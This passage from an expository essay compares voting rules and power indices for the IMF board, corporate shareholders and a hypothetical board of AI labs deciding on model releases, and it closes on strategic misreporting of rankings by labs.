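If the other 23 members vote at random, they give each candidate about 28 percent of the votes on average. The United States' votes then bring its favourite to about 44 percent. That candidate usually wins under plurality, unless enough of the other members happen to vote for the same rival.

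A runoff gives the opposition a second chance to unite, because the third candidate's supporters decide between the remaining two, as lab C does on the three-lab board. The United States seldom needs this second chance, because its favourite is rarely eliminated.

Under plurality, the United States also has more influence per vote. It has 0.043 of influence for each percentage point of the votes, about a third more than Argentina's group, Germany and Japan, which each have about 0.032. The gap is smaller under a runoff, where the United States has 0.040 and Germany has 0.037.

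### Comparing the rule with the reform

Assuming the Board uses plurality, the reform reduced Germany's influence by 0.013. Replacing plurality with a runoff would raise it by 0.023. Kurz and colleagues found that the choice of rule affected influence more than the reform did for 20 of the 24 members. The exceptions were China, Saudi Arabia and the groups led by Brazil and the Netherlands.

These four had the largest proportional changes in vote share. China's share rose by 60 percent, Saudi Arabia's fell by 28 percent, and the shares of the other two changed by 17 to 18 percent. No other member's share changed by more than 14 percent.

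When the IMF's voting weights changed, China's influence under plurality rose by 0.075, from 0.122 to 0.197, while a runoff would have added only 0.024 at the new weights. A large enough change in weights can therefore affect influence much more than this change of rule. For Germany, a runoff adds about as much influence as an extra 0.7 percentage points of the votes would under plurality, well below the 2.27 points that China gained.

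Under plurality, the reform added 0.0158 to the influence of Brazil's group, slightly less than the 0.0161 the group would gain from a runoff at the new weights. The group counts as an exception because the reform added more under the other two rules, 0.0175 under the runoff and 0.0169 under Copeland.

The sizes of all the members' gains and losses add up to about 0.44 for a switch from plurality to a runoff and 0.29 for the reform under plurality. China alone accounts for a quarter of the reform's total. The scores don't have to add up to a fixed amount, so the switch would lower the United States' influence by only 0.038 while raising the combined influence of the others by 0.40.

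But the choice of rule shifts more power than the reform only because plurality and the runoff distribute power so differently. If the Board had ruled out plurality and was choosing between a runoff and Copeland, the reform would matter more than the rule for 18 of the 24 members. The total shift between those two rules is about 0.15, compared with 0.32 for the reform under a runoff. The IMF result therefore depends mainly on whether a candidate can win with less than a majority, and much less on which majority procedure the Board uses.

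This result also depends on the reform being modest for most members. If the IMF had halved the US share, the change in weights would probably have mattered far more. Mayer and Napel also point out that members often delay or veto changes to quotas, while an unclear voting procedure leaves room to shift power without a new agreement on weights. Labs that had spent months negotiating their shares could likewise lose some of what they had won if they left "majority" undefined.

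Kurz and colleagues report that the main pattern stays the same if members can only swap neighbouring candidates in their rankings. When members' preferences tend to agree, the runoff is still best for everyone except the United States, which then does best under Copeland. However, the calculation starts with a fixed shortlist, so it does not measure who can keep a candidate off it.

### What has changed since

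The Board has had 25 directors since November 2024, when Sub-Saharan Africa gained a third seat. This was the first expansion since 1992, according to MyJoyOnline's *Ivory Coast's Ouattara takes up third Sub-Saharan Africa seat*. The seat gives the region another voice in discussions but no extra votes, because votes come from countries' quotas. The figures for the African groups are now out of date, since three directors share the votes that two held before.

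The US figure should still be about right. In August 2026 the United States held 16.49 percent of the votes, and the next planned reform was still waiting for enough members to consent, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*. That reform would raise total quotas by 50 percent but keep the distribution of votes the same, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*.

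The election procedure is still ambiguous. The IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions on Managing Director (MD) Selection* (2024) repeats the shortlist of three and the "majority of the votes cast" without specifying how the Board would reach a majority with three candidates. The question didn't arise in 2024 because Kristalina Georgieva was the only candidate and the Board chose her by consensus.

### From 24 directors to five or ten labs

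The same method applies directly to a board of labs. Before signing a charter, the labs could calculate each lab's influence under the proposed weights and rule, then recalculate it after changing only the weights or only the rule. A computer could do this easily for five to ten labs and three options.

On the three-lab board, the smallest lab has more influence under Copeland than under a runoff, while the largest has very slightly less. At the IMF, both differences are reversed. A lab therefore can't use either example as a general guide to choosing between these two rules.

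Influence also rises more smoothly with extra votes at the IMF than on a small board. Among IMF members other than the United States, influence under plurality rises almost in proportion to votes. On a small board, influence can stay the same as votes increase and then jump. For example, lab C's votes grew by half without adding any influence under three of the four rules.

Plurality favours the largest member at the IMF and on the three-lab board, but it does not always do so with five labs. The scores below come from counting swings on two five-lab boards with three options.

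| Votes | Rule | Largest lab | Each other lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Plurality | 0.593 | 0.333 |
| 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Copeland | 0.427 | 0.427 |
| 5, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Plurality | 0.864 | 0.198 |
| 5, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Copeland | 0.903 | 0.149 |

The first board follows the IMF pattern. Any three of its five labs have a majority, so all five have equal influence under Copeland, while plurality favours the largest lab.

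On the second board, the largest lab has 5 of the 13 votes and needs only one ally for a majority. Under Copeland, it loses a two-way contest only if all four other labs oppose it. Under plurality, three of the other labs can outvote it 6 to 5 if the fourth supports a third option. So the largest lab should prefer Copeland and the smaller labs plurality. A runoff doesn't restore the IMF pattern either, since it gives the largest lab a power of 0.895 and each of the others 0.148.

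The weights also matter more on this board than they did for most IMF members. Going from 3 votes to 5 raises the largest lab's share of the votes from 27 to 38 percent, and its influence rises by 0.27 under plurality and 0.48 under Copeland. Switching between those two rules changes its influence by 0.17 when it has 3 votes and by 0.04 when it has 5.

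## Does more influence mean getting one's way?

All the scores so far measure whether a lab can change the decision. A lab bargaining over a charter may care more about whether it will like the decisions. *Success* is how well the decision matches a lab's own ranking, whether or not the lab caused it.

Suppose the board uses plurality voting, and A holds 8 of the 14 votes, B 4 and C 2. A is a dictator and C is a null player. But if C happens to rank the options as A does, C gets its first choice every time.

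The opposite happened in the original release decision, where the labs had 6, 5 and 3 votes. B and C were both pivotal, but release won under plurality even though both ranked it last. Holding back would have won if C had ranked it first, and limited release would have won if B had ranked it first.

The political theorist Brian Barry used the word "luck" for success without power. According to *Power and Luck* (2012), he defined power as the ability to change outcomes in the direction one wants. Influence scores are broader because they also count changes that the lab would regret.

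With yes-or-no votes, influence and success go together as long as every pattern of votes is equally likely. A pivotal lab always gets its way, and a lab that isn't pivotal agrees with the result half the time, so

success = influence + (1 − influence)/2 = (1 + influence)/2

At a quota of 8, each of the three labs has an influence of 1/2 and a success of 3/4, which fits the formula success = 1/2 + influence/2. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) proves that this formula holds for every yes-or-no voting rule only if all patterns of votes are equally likely. With three or more options, the formula can fail even when all patterns are equally likely.

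### Two measures of success

Hörner and colleagues measure success in two ways. *First-choice success* is the probability that a member's favourite option wins. *Average-rank success* also gives credit for lower places. With m options, each decision scores

(number of options the member ranks below the winner) / (m − 1)

and the measure is the average score over all profiles. With three options, a first choice scores 1, a second choice 1/2 and a last choice 0. A dictator scores 1 on both measures. Under impartial culture, a null player still gets its first choice with probability 1/m, and its average-rank success is 1/2.

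If all members have equal votes, plurality gives each of them the highest possible first-choice success, and Borda gives each the highest possible average-rank success. Hörner and colleagues prove this for any number of members and options, comparing all rules that treat members alike and assuming that no member's preferences are statistically different from the others'.

Equal members have equal success, so a rule that maximises their total success also maximises each member's. On every profile, plurality picks the option that the most members rank first, so no other rule could give more members their first choice. Borda maximises total average-rank success, because it picks the option with the most Borda points, and an option's points are the sum of the members' scores multiplied by m − 1.

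The theorem in an earlier version, Hörner, Mayer and Napel (2024), *Voting Rules and Voting Success in Weighted Committees and Shareholder Meetings*, doesn't state the condition that the rule must treat members alike. Without this condition, any member would do best under a rule that made that member a dictator.

When votes are unequal, plurality and Borda still maximise total success if each member's success is weighted by its votes. But an individual member may do better under another rule, and even a very small inequality in votes can change which rule is best for it.

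### Success on the three-lab board

The next table gives the success of labs with 6, 5 and 3 votes when the board chooses among three options, under impartial culture. Hörner and colleagues calculated the plurality, runoff and Copeland figures for shareholders with 45, 35 and 20 percent of the votes. Their figures apply to the labs because the two boards are equivalent under those rules. The Borda figures come from the same hand count as the influence scores.

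| Measure | Rule | A (6 votes) | B (5 votes) | C (3 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice success | Plurality | 0.778 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| | Runoff | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| | Copeland | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.630 |
| | Borda | 0.667 | 0.611 | 0.528 |
| Average-rank success | Plurality | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| | Runoff | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.722 |
| | Copeland | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| | Borda | 0.806 | 0.764 | 0.667 |
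| Chance of getting last choice | Plurality | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| | Runoff | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| | Copeland | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| | Borda | 0.056 | 0.083 | 0.194 |

Lab A has slightly more influence under Borda than under plurality (0.681 to 0.667), but it gets its first choice much more often under plurality. Under plurality, A has complete control two thirds of the time. The rest of the time, B and C agree on a favourite, and A shares that favourite in a third of these cases. A therefore gets its first choice with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 7/9.

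Under Borda, A can often decide only between two options, and its favourite may not be one of them. A gets its second choice 28 percent of the time under Borda and 11 percent under plurality. It gets its first choice exactly as often under Borda as under the runoff, although it has much more influence under Borda.

Lab B has the most influence under Borda. Its average-rank success is also highest there, but only by 0.014. If it mainly wants its first choice, it should ask for a runoff, which raises its chance of getting it from 61 to 67 percent.

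C has the most influence under Copeland and also does best on both measures of success. It gets its first choice 63 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent under plurality or the runoff and 53 percent under Borda.

A lab that considers one option disastrous might care most about avoiding its last choice. By that measure, A and B do best under Borda and C does best under the runoff. C decides the runoff whenever A and B disagree, so it gets its last choice only if they both rank that option first, which happens one time in nine.

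These differences could change the result if the labs voted on which rule to use. When they cared only about influence and expected three options per decision, Borda beat every other rule. If they cared about getting their first choice instead, Borda would lose to all three other rules. Plurality would beat it 9 to 5, Copeland 8 to 6, and the runoff 8 to 0, with A indifferent.

A lab might also not know whether it will be the largest or the smallest in a few years. If it had an equal chance of ending up in A's, B's or C's position, its first-choice success would be 0.630 under plurality, the runoff or Copeland, and 0.602 under Borda. Its average-rank success would be highest under Copeland, at 0.750, followed by Borda at 0.745. A lab that is unsure of its future size therefore has much less reason to fight over the rule.

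Success follows votes most closely under Borda, as influence does. For the shareholders with 45, 35 and 20 percent, Hörner and colleagues found a correlation between votes and average-rank success of 0.999 under Borda, 0.92 under the runoff and 0.80 under plurality. Under Copeland, all three shareholders are equally successful.

### Shareholders of large companies

Hörner and colleagues also calculated success for the shareholders of large American companies. They used the S&P 100 index as of the beginning of 2022, leaving out companies with several classes of shares, such as Alphabet and Meta. For each of the remaining 92, they modelled the ten largest shareholders choosing among three options. They treated all the other shares as a mass of tiny holdings, which split evenly among the six possible rankings of the options if preferences are independent. The ten large shareholders' rankings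 can combine in 6¹⁰ ways, or about 60 million, and a computer went through all of them for each company.

The largest shareholder held 10.8 percent of the shares on average, and the tenth-largest held 1.1 percent. At Oracle, T-Mobile US and Walmart, the largest shareholder was in effect a dictator under all four rules despite holding less than half the shares. Hörner and colleagues excluded these companies from the comparison, which left 89.

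The theorem for equal votes predicted most of the results, though they had expected it to be of little practical use because small changes in weights matter so much on three-member boards. The largest shareholders in all 89 companies had their highest first-choice success under plurality, as did 657 of the 890 shareholders overall. Under Borda, 739 of the 890 had their highest average-rank success. The pattern was even stronger when shareholders' preferences tended to agree. The main exceptions were 33 third-largest shareholders, who had their highest average-rank success under Copeland, and 29 second-largest shareholders, who had their highest first-choice success under a runoff.

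The best rule typically raised a shareholder's success by only 1 to 3 percent, but extra votes didn't raise it much either. In most companies, the tenth-largest shareholder would have gained more from replacing its worst rule with its best than from swapping holdings with the seventh-largest.

Assuming that Apple shareholders' preferences tend to agree, replacing plurality with Borda would have added 0.012 to the tenth-largest shareholder's average-rank success. To gain about as much under plurality, that shareholder would have had to buy another 1.41 percent of the company for around $38 billion.

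Influence also predicted success very well. In a regression that explained 99 percent of the variation, average-rank success was about

0.51 + 0.50 × the yes-or-no Penrose-Banzhaf index

with a deduction of up to 0.012 for rules other than Borda. This is almost the formula for yes-or-no votes.

The regression would be a poor guide to the three labs' success. Each has a yes-or-no score of 1/2, so the formula predicts an average-rank success of about 0.75 for all of them. That is correct under Copeland, but under plurality, lab A scores 0.833 and the other two score 0.667. A lab with 43 percent of the votes is also in a very different position from a typical large shareholder with 11 percent. Hörner and colleagues also acknowledge that most shareholder votes are yes-or-no decisions with little dissent, so their results may apply mainly to the informal choices made before those votes.

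### What should a lab bargain for?

Most labs presumably want influence because they want particular decisions, which is a good reason to calculate success first. The published version of *Success Versus Decisiveness* (Laruelle, Valenciano and Martinez, 2006) argues that success is important for judging voting rules. The 2004 draft quotes Axel Moberg's account of the European Union's negotiations at Nice in 2000. In his account, governments wanted to protect their essential interests together with like-minded countries, and he saw little sign that they wanted their own votes to be decisive.

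The draft compares the rule the governments agreed at Nice with one later proposed by a convention on the Union's future. If all 25 countries voted at random, 3.6 percent of proposals would pass under the Nice rule and 22.5 percent under the convention's rule. The convention's rule would give every country more influence and more overall success. But proposals that Malta opposed, for example, would pass 20.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 percent under the Nice rule. A government that mainly feared being outvoted would have had good reason to prefer the Nice rule, even though it would have less influence under it.

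A lab should therefore consider whether it would be worse to fail to block a proposal it opposes or to fail to pass one it supports. Overall success averages the chance of blocking the first kind of proposal with the chance of passing the second, but the two chances are easy to calculate separately.

The argument for bargaining over influence is that a lab that usually agrees with its rivals could do well for years by luck, without any influence, and then have no way to stop them if they changed their minds. Influence also helps in negotiations, because others have a reason to offer concessions to a lab that can change the result. Kurz and colleagues make a similar point about lobbyists, who want to know which members are worth persuading.

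For lab A, the choice between plurality and Borda is fairly easy. Plurality gives it 0.014 less influence than Borda but raises its chance of getting its first choice by 11 percentage points. Lab B's choice between Borda and a runoff is harder. Moving to a runoff lowers its influence by 0.042, raises its chance of getting its first choice by less than 6 points, and doubles its risk of getting its last choice.

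### What should an outsider measure?

A regulator might want to know whether one lab controls the board's safety decisions. A record of success is weak evidence of control, because a null player that shares the dictator's preferences has a perfect record. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, illustrate the problem with a man who prays for rain only when the forecast predicts it. Rain usually follows his prayers, but it would have come anyway. They argue that assessing a voter's power means asking what would have happened if that person had voted differently and everything before the vote had stayed the same. This is a good reason for an outsider to assess control by influence rather than by success.

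Measuring success can still reveal a problem that measuring influence does not. Ingham and Kolodny discuss *persistent minorities*, groups that the same majority outvotes every time. Members of such a group have a serious complaint even if each has as much voting power as anyone in the majority. Similarly, under Copeland, C has the same influence as A and B, but it could lose every decision if A and B always agreed with each other. A regulator would want to know this, especially if C were the only lab urging caution.

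Courts and lawmakers have struggled with a similar question in company law, where controlling shareholders owe special duties to the company and its other investors. A court treated Elon Musk as a controlling shareholder of Tesla when he held only 22 percent of its voting stock. Delaware lawmakers then decided that a holding of less than one third could not establish control by itself.

In *Shareholder Voting Power*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, law professor Jonathon Zytnick tested this kind of threshold with a measure of voting power. When a company's largest shareholder held 25 to 30 percent, that shareholder was decisive in more than 99 percent of possible coalitions in nearly a third of cases. The size of the largest holding explained only about half of the variation in voting power, but size and the concentration of the other large holdings together explained 84 percent.

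On the lab board, A and B each hold more than a third of the votes, yet under Copeland neither has more influence than C, so a threshold based on votes would be misleading here too. Zytnick also cautions that voting power is only one part of control. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What History Tells Us About Non-Majority Control* (2026) describes a line of Delaware decisions that considered several sources of influence over a company's conduct and accepted that smaller holdings could support a finding of control. A regulator taking that approach would also check whether the other labs depended on A for chips or money.

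## What changes when labs' preferences are related?

If B and C bought their chips from A, or all three labs shared an investor, their rankings of the options would probably be related. The influence scores are based on impartial culture, the assumption that the labs' rankings are independent and that all six possible rankings are equally likely. Both parts of this assumption look doubtful for safety decisions. An alarming test result could push every lab towards caution at once, and few labs would rank limited release below both full release and holding the model back.

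### Objections to equally likely votes

In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) raised the same problem with the yes-or-no indices. They argued that power indices either ignore what governments want or include it in ways that give unstable and misleading results. They also objected that the indices leave out who sets the agenda.

A follow-up, *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, adds that assuming every possible state of the world is equally likely makes the conclusions depend heavily on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. The same problem arises for the lab board. Suppose the board splits limited release into two options, one for cyberdefenders and one for life scientists. The labs' opinions haven't changed, but under impartial culture the chance that a given lab ranks "hold back" first falls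 from 1/3 to 1/4, and A's influence under plurality rises from 0.667 to 0.750.

Felsenthal and Machover (2003) answer a similar objection in *A Priori Voting Power*. They argue that it is safe to assign equal probabilities to a finite list of clearly distinct, indivisible possibilities. This works for patterns of yes and no votes, but it is less convincing for release decisions, because whoever drafts the ballot can nearly always divide an option.

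Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the assumption of random voting against election results. If people voted as if they were tossing coins, the winner's percentage margin would shrink with the square root of the number of voters. A state with a hundred times as many voters would then have a margin a tenth as large. In US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting curve makes that margin about half as large. In elections to American legislatures and national elections in Europe, margins also shrank much less with the number of voters than the square-root rule predicts.

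They attribute this to national and regional swings, which move many voters in the same direction. To check, they removed the national swings from the presidential data and shuffled congressional districts between states at random. The square-root pattern then appeared almost exactly.

These findings most undermine Penrose's square-root law, which relies on large electorates splitting almost evenly. Gelman and colleagues conclude that giving countries or states votes in proportion to their populations is basically fair. The findings are only indirect evidence about labs, which don't have electorates. But votes in small bodies aren't independent either. Kaniovski's *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications to Voting Theory* uses votes in the nine-member US Supreme Court as evidence of this.

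### What the defenders are defending

Felsenthal and Machover accept that real members don't vote at random. In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (2000), they say an index treats the decision rule as an "empty shell" and measures only the power the rule provides. They think a constitution shouldn't build in its members' current alliances, because these change from year to year and from issue to issue. Britain and Spain, for example, might be at opposite extremes on fishing but close on another issue.

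*A Priori Voting Power* compares equal voting power to equality before the law, which doesn't make people equally successful. In 1995 the four largest members of the European Union had 10 votes each, but the designers of that rule weren't trying to make them equally influential in practice. Influence also depends on diplomatic skill and the strength of each government's interests. According to Felsenthal and Machover, a voting power index is still useful for studying these factors, because it provides a benchmark for measuring how much a member gains or loses from them.

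*Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, a laboratory study, offers some evidence that votes themselves confer power. Participants met in supervised online chat rooms, meant to make vote trading the main political force. Two standard indices reflected the power of each block of votes, while vote shares did not. Because the experiment kept out old alliances, it can't show how much they matter.

The defenders are right that a charter needs an assessment that doesn't depend on which labs happen to be friendly this year, though A's score shouldn't be read as a forecast of how often A will sway the board, as the critics say. But the need for such an assessment doesn't justify a benchmark that assumes labs vote independently. Knowing nothing about the members is no reason to assume independence, since, as Gelman and colleagues point out, an analyst can treat all voters alike and still assume that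 they tend to vote together.

Kurz and colleagues conceded in 2019 that impartial culture has limited empirical support. A reasonable response is to repeat the calculations under other assumptions and see which conclusions still hold, and their 2020 revision includes such a check.

### Drawing rankings from an urn

An urn holds six balls, one for each ranking of three options. The first lab draws a ball and adopts that ranking. It then returns the ball and adds another for the same ranking, so the second lab has a 2/7 chance of drawing the first lab's ranking, instead of 1/6. The second lab also returns its ball and adds a matching one, so the third lab draws from eight balls.

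With no extra balls, this *urn model* is the same as impartial culture. Adding more balls after each draw makes the labs' rankings more alike. Adding one ball gives the *impartial anonymous culture*, in which every count of how many labs hold each ranking is equally likely. For three labs and six rankings there are 56 such counts. All the labs have the same ranking in six of them, so they agree completely 11 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent under impartial culture.

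With two options, influence under the impartial anonymous culture equals the Shapley-Shubik index. Kaniovski and Das (2015) found in *Measuring voting power in games with correlated votes using Bahadur's parametrisation* that both this index and the Penrose-Banzhaf index tend to overestimate power when votes are positively correlated. The Shapley-Shubik index was usually closer to the true figure.

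The next table shows influence on the three-lab board when there are three options. The first figure in each pair assumes independent rankings, and the second is what Kurz and colleagues found with one extra ball.

| Rule | A (6 votes) | B (5 votes) | C (3 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.667 → 0.571 | 0.444 → 0.393 | 0.444 → 0.393 |
| Runoff | 0.556 → 0.482 | 0.556 → 0.482 | 0.500 → 0.429 |
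| Borda | 0.681 → 0.616 | 0.597 → 0.554 | 0.361 → 0.304 |
| Copeland | 0.551 → 0.473 | 0.551 → 0.473 | 0.551 → 0.473 |

When preferences are related, every lab has less influence under every rule, because a single lab can rarely change a decision on which the others agree. Under plurality, A decides the outcome alone unless B and C share a first choice. After B's draw, the urn holds seven balls, and three of them have B's first choice on top. The chance that C shares that choice is therefore 3/7, compared with 1/3 when preferences are unrelated, so A's influence falls from 2/3 to 4/7.

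With three options, the advice to each lab stays the same, because A and B each still have their greatest influence under Borda and C still has its greatest under Copeland. C's influence under Borda falls by 16 percent, proportionally more than A's or B's, because C depends on sharp disagreement between the two larger labs.

With four options, the similarity changes one result by removing a cycle in the labs' preferences over voting rules. The cycle occurs when rankings are independent, because A then has slightly more influence under plurality than under Borda. With one extra ball, A's influence is 0.723 under Borda and 0.720 under plurality, and A and B both prefer Borda to every other rule. Such a small change in assumptions can reverse the result, so the labs shouldn't put much weight on either version.

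Adding one extra ball is also a mild test. With three options, the second lab draws the extra ball one time in seven. With five options, the urn starts with 120 balls, so the second lab draws the extra one only one time in 121, and the scores barely change. Adding six balls would be a tougher test for three options, because the second lab would then copy the first lab half the time. That would lower A's influence under plurality to 0.333 and the other labs' to 0.241.

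If the labs always agreed, no lab could change the decision on its own under plurality, the runoff or Copeland. Under Borda, A and B would each keep an influence of 0.25, because either could still defeat an option that the other two labs rank first.

At the IMF, one extra ball has a much larger effect, halving the United States' influence under plurality from 0.703 to 0.352. With 24 directors, the extra balls build up over many draws, so one ranking often becomes common and close results become rare. Copeland then gives the United States the most influence, at 0.365, and plurality the least. For most members, the choice of rule still matters more than the 2016 reform. Germany, for example, lost 0.009 from the reform under plurality and would gain 0.011 from a runoff.

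### Options from strict to lax

The urn model makes labs' preferences similar regardless of what the options are. But the release options have a natural order, from holding back through limited release to full release. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012) gives emission standards and capital requirements as examples of policies whose options are ordered in the same way.

Preferences are *single-peaked* if each member has an ideal point on such a scale and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Four of the six rankings fit this pattern. The other two put limited release last, so they place both extremes above the compromise. All three labs had single-peaked rankings in the original release decision.

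If we order the labs from strictest favourite to laxest and add up their votes in that order, the lab that takes the total past half is the *weighted median member*. Its favourite beats any stricter option, because this lab and all the laxer ones prefer it and together have a majority. It also beats any laxer option, because this lab and all the stricter ones have a majority too. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2016) uses this reasoning for weighted assemblies that decide by simple majority. The median member's favourite is the Condorcet winner, so Copeland selects it. Majority cycles can't occur, and the charter's tie-breaking clause no longer matters.

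On the three-lab board, any two labs have a majority, so the weighted median member is the lab with the middle position, whatever its weight. In the release decision, B was the strictest and A the laxest, so C, with 3 of the 14 votes, decided the result under Copeland.

Plurality can eliminate the middle option because it counts only first places. The next table shows whose favourite wins when preferences are single-peaked and each lab has a different favourite.

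| Lab in the middle | Plurality | Runoff | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | A |
| B | A | B | B | B |
| C | A | A or B, whichever C prefers | C | C |

Under plurality, A's favourite wins whether it is in the middle or at one end. Under the runoff, the middle option wins unless it is C's favourite, which is eliminated after the first count. Borda always picks the middle option here. That option gets 2 points for each of its own lab's votes and 1 for each of the other labs' votes, so an option at one end can beat it only if the lab that favours that end has a majority of the votes.

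Some of the labs may also share a favourite. If each lab independently holds one of the four single-peaked rankings with equal probability, there are 64 equally likely profiles. Limited release wins in 36 of them under plurality, 40 under the runoff, 44 under Copeland and 48 under Borda. In the four profiles where it wins under Borda but not Copeland, two labs share an extreme favourite, and the third ranks limited release first and that favourite last.

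Weight matters more on other boards, such as one where five labs have 5, 2, 2, 2 and 2 votes. The largest lab is the weighted median member there unless it is at one end of the line. If every order of the labs is equally likely, it therefore has control under Copeland 60 percent of the time, with only 38 percent of the votes. That 60 percent is also its Shapley-Shubik score.

*Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* applies this idea to assemblies of countries. If citizens of the same country have somewhat similar views, and each delegate takes the position of their country's median voter, a fair voting rule must give delegates Shapley-Shubik scores proportional to their countries' populations. Like the election data, this result weakens the case for the square-root law.

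A supermajority requirement would change the middle lab's influence. With a quota of 10, the board can replace one option with another only if A and B both agree. If C's favourite lies between theirs, no other option can defeat it, but the same is true of every option from A's favourite to B's, so the rule does not lead the board to choose C's.

The value of the middle position depends on whether the same lab always holds it. If C stood between A and B on every decision, it would always get its way under Copeland, though its influence score would be no higher than theirs. Felsenthal and Machover doubt that the EU's Council had a stable order of this kind, since its members changed places from one issue to the next. Labs might also change places if, for example, one is strict about biological risks but lax about cybersecurity. Some release decisions also don't fit on a single scale.

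### When B and C always vote together

Suppose B and C agree to submit the same ranking in every decision. Together they have 8 of the 14 votes, so their joint first choice always wins under plurality, the runoff and Copeland. A becomes a null player despite having more votes than any other lab.

Under Borda with three options, B and C together would need more than two thirds of the votes to dictate every decision, but they have only 57 percent. The following profile shows how A can still win.

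| Lab | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | limited release | release | hold back |
| B | 5 | hold back | limited release | release |
| C | 3 | hold back | limited release | release |

Holding back wins under plurality, the runoff and Copeland, but limited release wins under Borda with 20 points (6 × 2 + 8 × 1), compared with 16 for holding back and 6 for release.

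If A's ranking is independent of the alliance's, A has an influence of 0.417 under Borda and the alliance has 0.917. A's score overstates its power because only one of A's six rankings can defeat the alliance's first choice, as in the table. The alliance therefore gets that choice five times out of six.

The alliance also needs a way to settle its joint ranking. If B and C vote on it by weight, B always wins with 5 of their 8 votes. B would then need just 36 percent of the board's votes to control it under plurality, the runoff or Copeland, and C would lose all its influence. If they took turns, each would have full control half the time, for an average influence of 0.5. With three options and independent rankings, each would have an influence of 0.444 under plurality and 0.551 under Copeland without the pact, so taking turns is better for both under plurality and slightly worse under Copeland.

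Garrett and Tsebelis asked why four Mediterranean countries would vote as a bloc in the EU's Council, since their combined score would fall from about 0.33 to 0.25. Felsenthal and Machover replied that these normalised scores show only shares of power. The bloc's probability of being decisive would be 0.355, more than 0.325, the sum of the four countries' separate probabilities. They also warned that such a sum has no clear meaning, because several members can be decisive at once.

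Other indices build in lasting alliances, called *a priori unions*. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) develops one such index and applies it to the IMF. But the index it extends assumes that only the smallest winning coalitions form, because their members each get the largest possible share of the rewards. That assumption suits a contest over money better than a decision about whether a model is safe.

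B and C could also vote the same way without a pact, simply because they agree. As long as they did, A would be just as powerless under plurality, the runoff and Copeland. But A could try to win C over with a concession such as tighter safeguards, and C would be free to accept. If a pact bound C to vote with B, A would have to persuade the whole alliance.

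## Can a lab gain control by misreporting its ranking or choosing the options?

The calculations so far assume that every lab submits its true ranking, but a lab that knows the others' views can sometimes get a result it prefers by submitting a different one. In the original release decision, release won under plurality although B and C both ranked it last. Either one alone could have prevented this by voting for its second choice. But if both had switched, B's votes would have gone to limited release and C's to holding back, and release would still have won.

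Someone also has to decide which options go on the ballot and in what order, and that decision can determine the result even if every lab votes honestly.

### What the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules out

A voting rule is *manipulable* if, on at least one profile, a member can get a result it prefers by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every significant voting system without an element of chance has this weakness, and Mark Satterthwaite published a proof of the same result in 1975. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, set out the conditions. Suppose there are at least three options, members may hold any ranking of them, and the rule always picks a single winner without using chance. Then at least one of the following is true:

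- One member is a dictator.
- Some option can never win.
- The rule is manipulable.

The theorem doesn't require members to have equal votes, so it covers weighted boards. If the labs held 8, 4 and 2 votes, plurality would not be manipulable, but only because A would be a dictator. With 6, 5 and 3 votes, no lab is a dictator under any of the four rules and every option can win, so all four rules are manipulable.

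Each condition suggests a way to avoid the problem. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) notes that a rule with only two options is safe as long as extra support never hurts an option. Gibbard proved in 1977 that a rule that uses chance is safe only if it draws lots among rules that either depend on one member's ballot or allow only two options to win. The board could, for example, pick a lab with probability proportional to its votes and adopt that lab's favourite. No lab would have a reason to lie, but A would make 43 percent of the decisions on average, and a lottery would be very hard to defend after a dangerous release.

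Limiting the possible rankings is more promising. If the options run from strict to lax and every lab's ranking is single-peaked, the board can ask each lab only for its favourite and adopt the weighted median. A lab on the strict side of the median can change the result only by naming something laxer than the median, which moves the result further from its favourite. Conitzer and Walsh describe this median rule as safe from manipulation for equal voters, and the same reasoning applies to weighted votes.

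Copeland picks the same option when everyone is honest, but it doesn't have the same protection. In the original release decision, limited release wins under Copeland. B's true ranking is hold back, limited release, release. If B moves limited release to last place, release beats limited release by 11 to 3, limited release still beats holding back by 9 to 5, and holding back still beats release by 8 to 6. This false cycle leaves the three options tied, so B gets its first choice if the charter breaks ties in favour of holding back.

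This is consistent with a theorem by Campbell and Kelly, which *Condorcet's Principle and the Preference Reversal Paradox* (2017) restates. If every allowed profile has a Condorcet winner, choosing that winner is the only safe rule that has no dictator and lets every option win. The theorem covers only false ballots that leave a Condorcet winner in place, and B's ballot leaves none. The board could reject any ballot that puts the middle option last, but Conitzer and Walsh object that this would force members who really hold such rankings to misreport them.

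Single-peaked rankings are not enough to protect Borda either. *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count* shows that, when the set of possible rankings is reasonably varied, Borda is safe from misreporting under every tie-break only if all the rankings are rotations of a single one, such as abc, bca and cab. Nothing about safety decisions suggests that labs' rankings would follow that pattern.

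### How often a lab could gain

The theorem shows only that some lab could gain by misreporting on at least one profile. For the three-lab board with three options, all 216 profiles can be checked by hand. The table gives the number of profiles on which each lab could gain by misreporting, if it knew the other two labs' rankings and those labs voted honestly. Copeland ties go to whichever option comes first in a fixed order.

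| Rule | A (6 votes) | B (5 votes) | C (3 votes) | At least one lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
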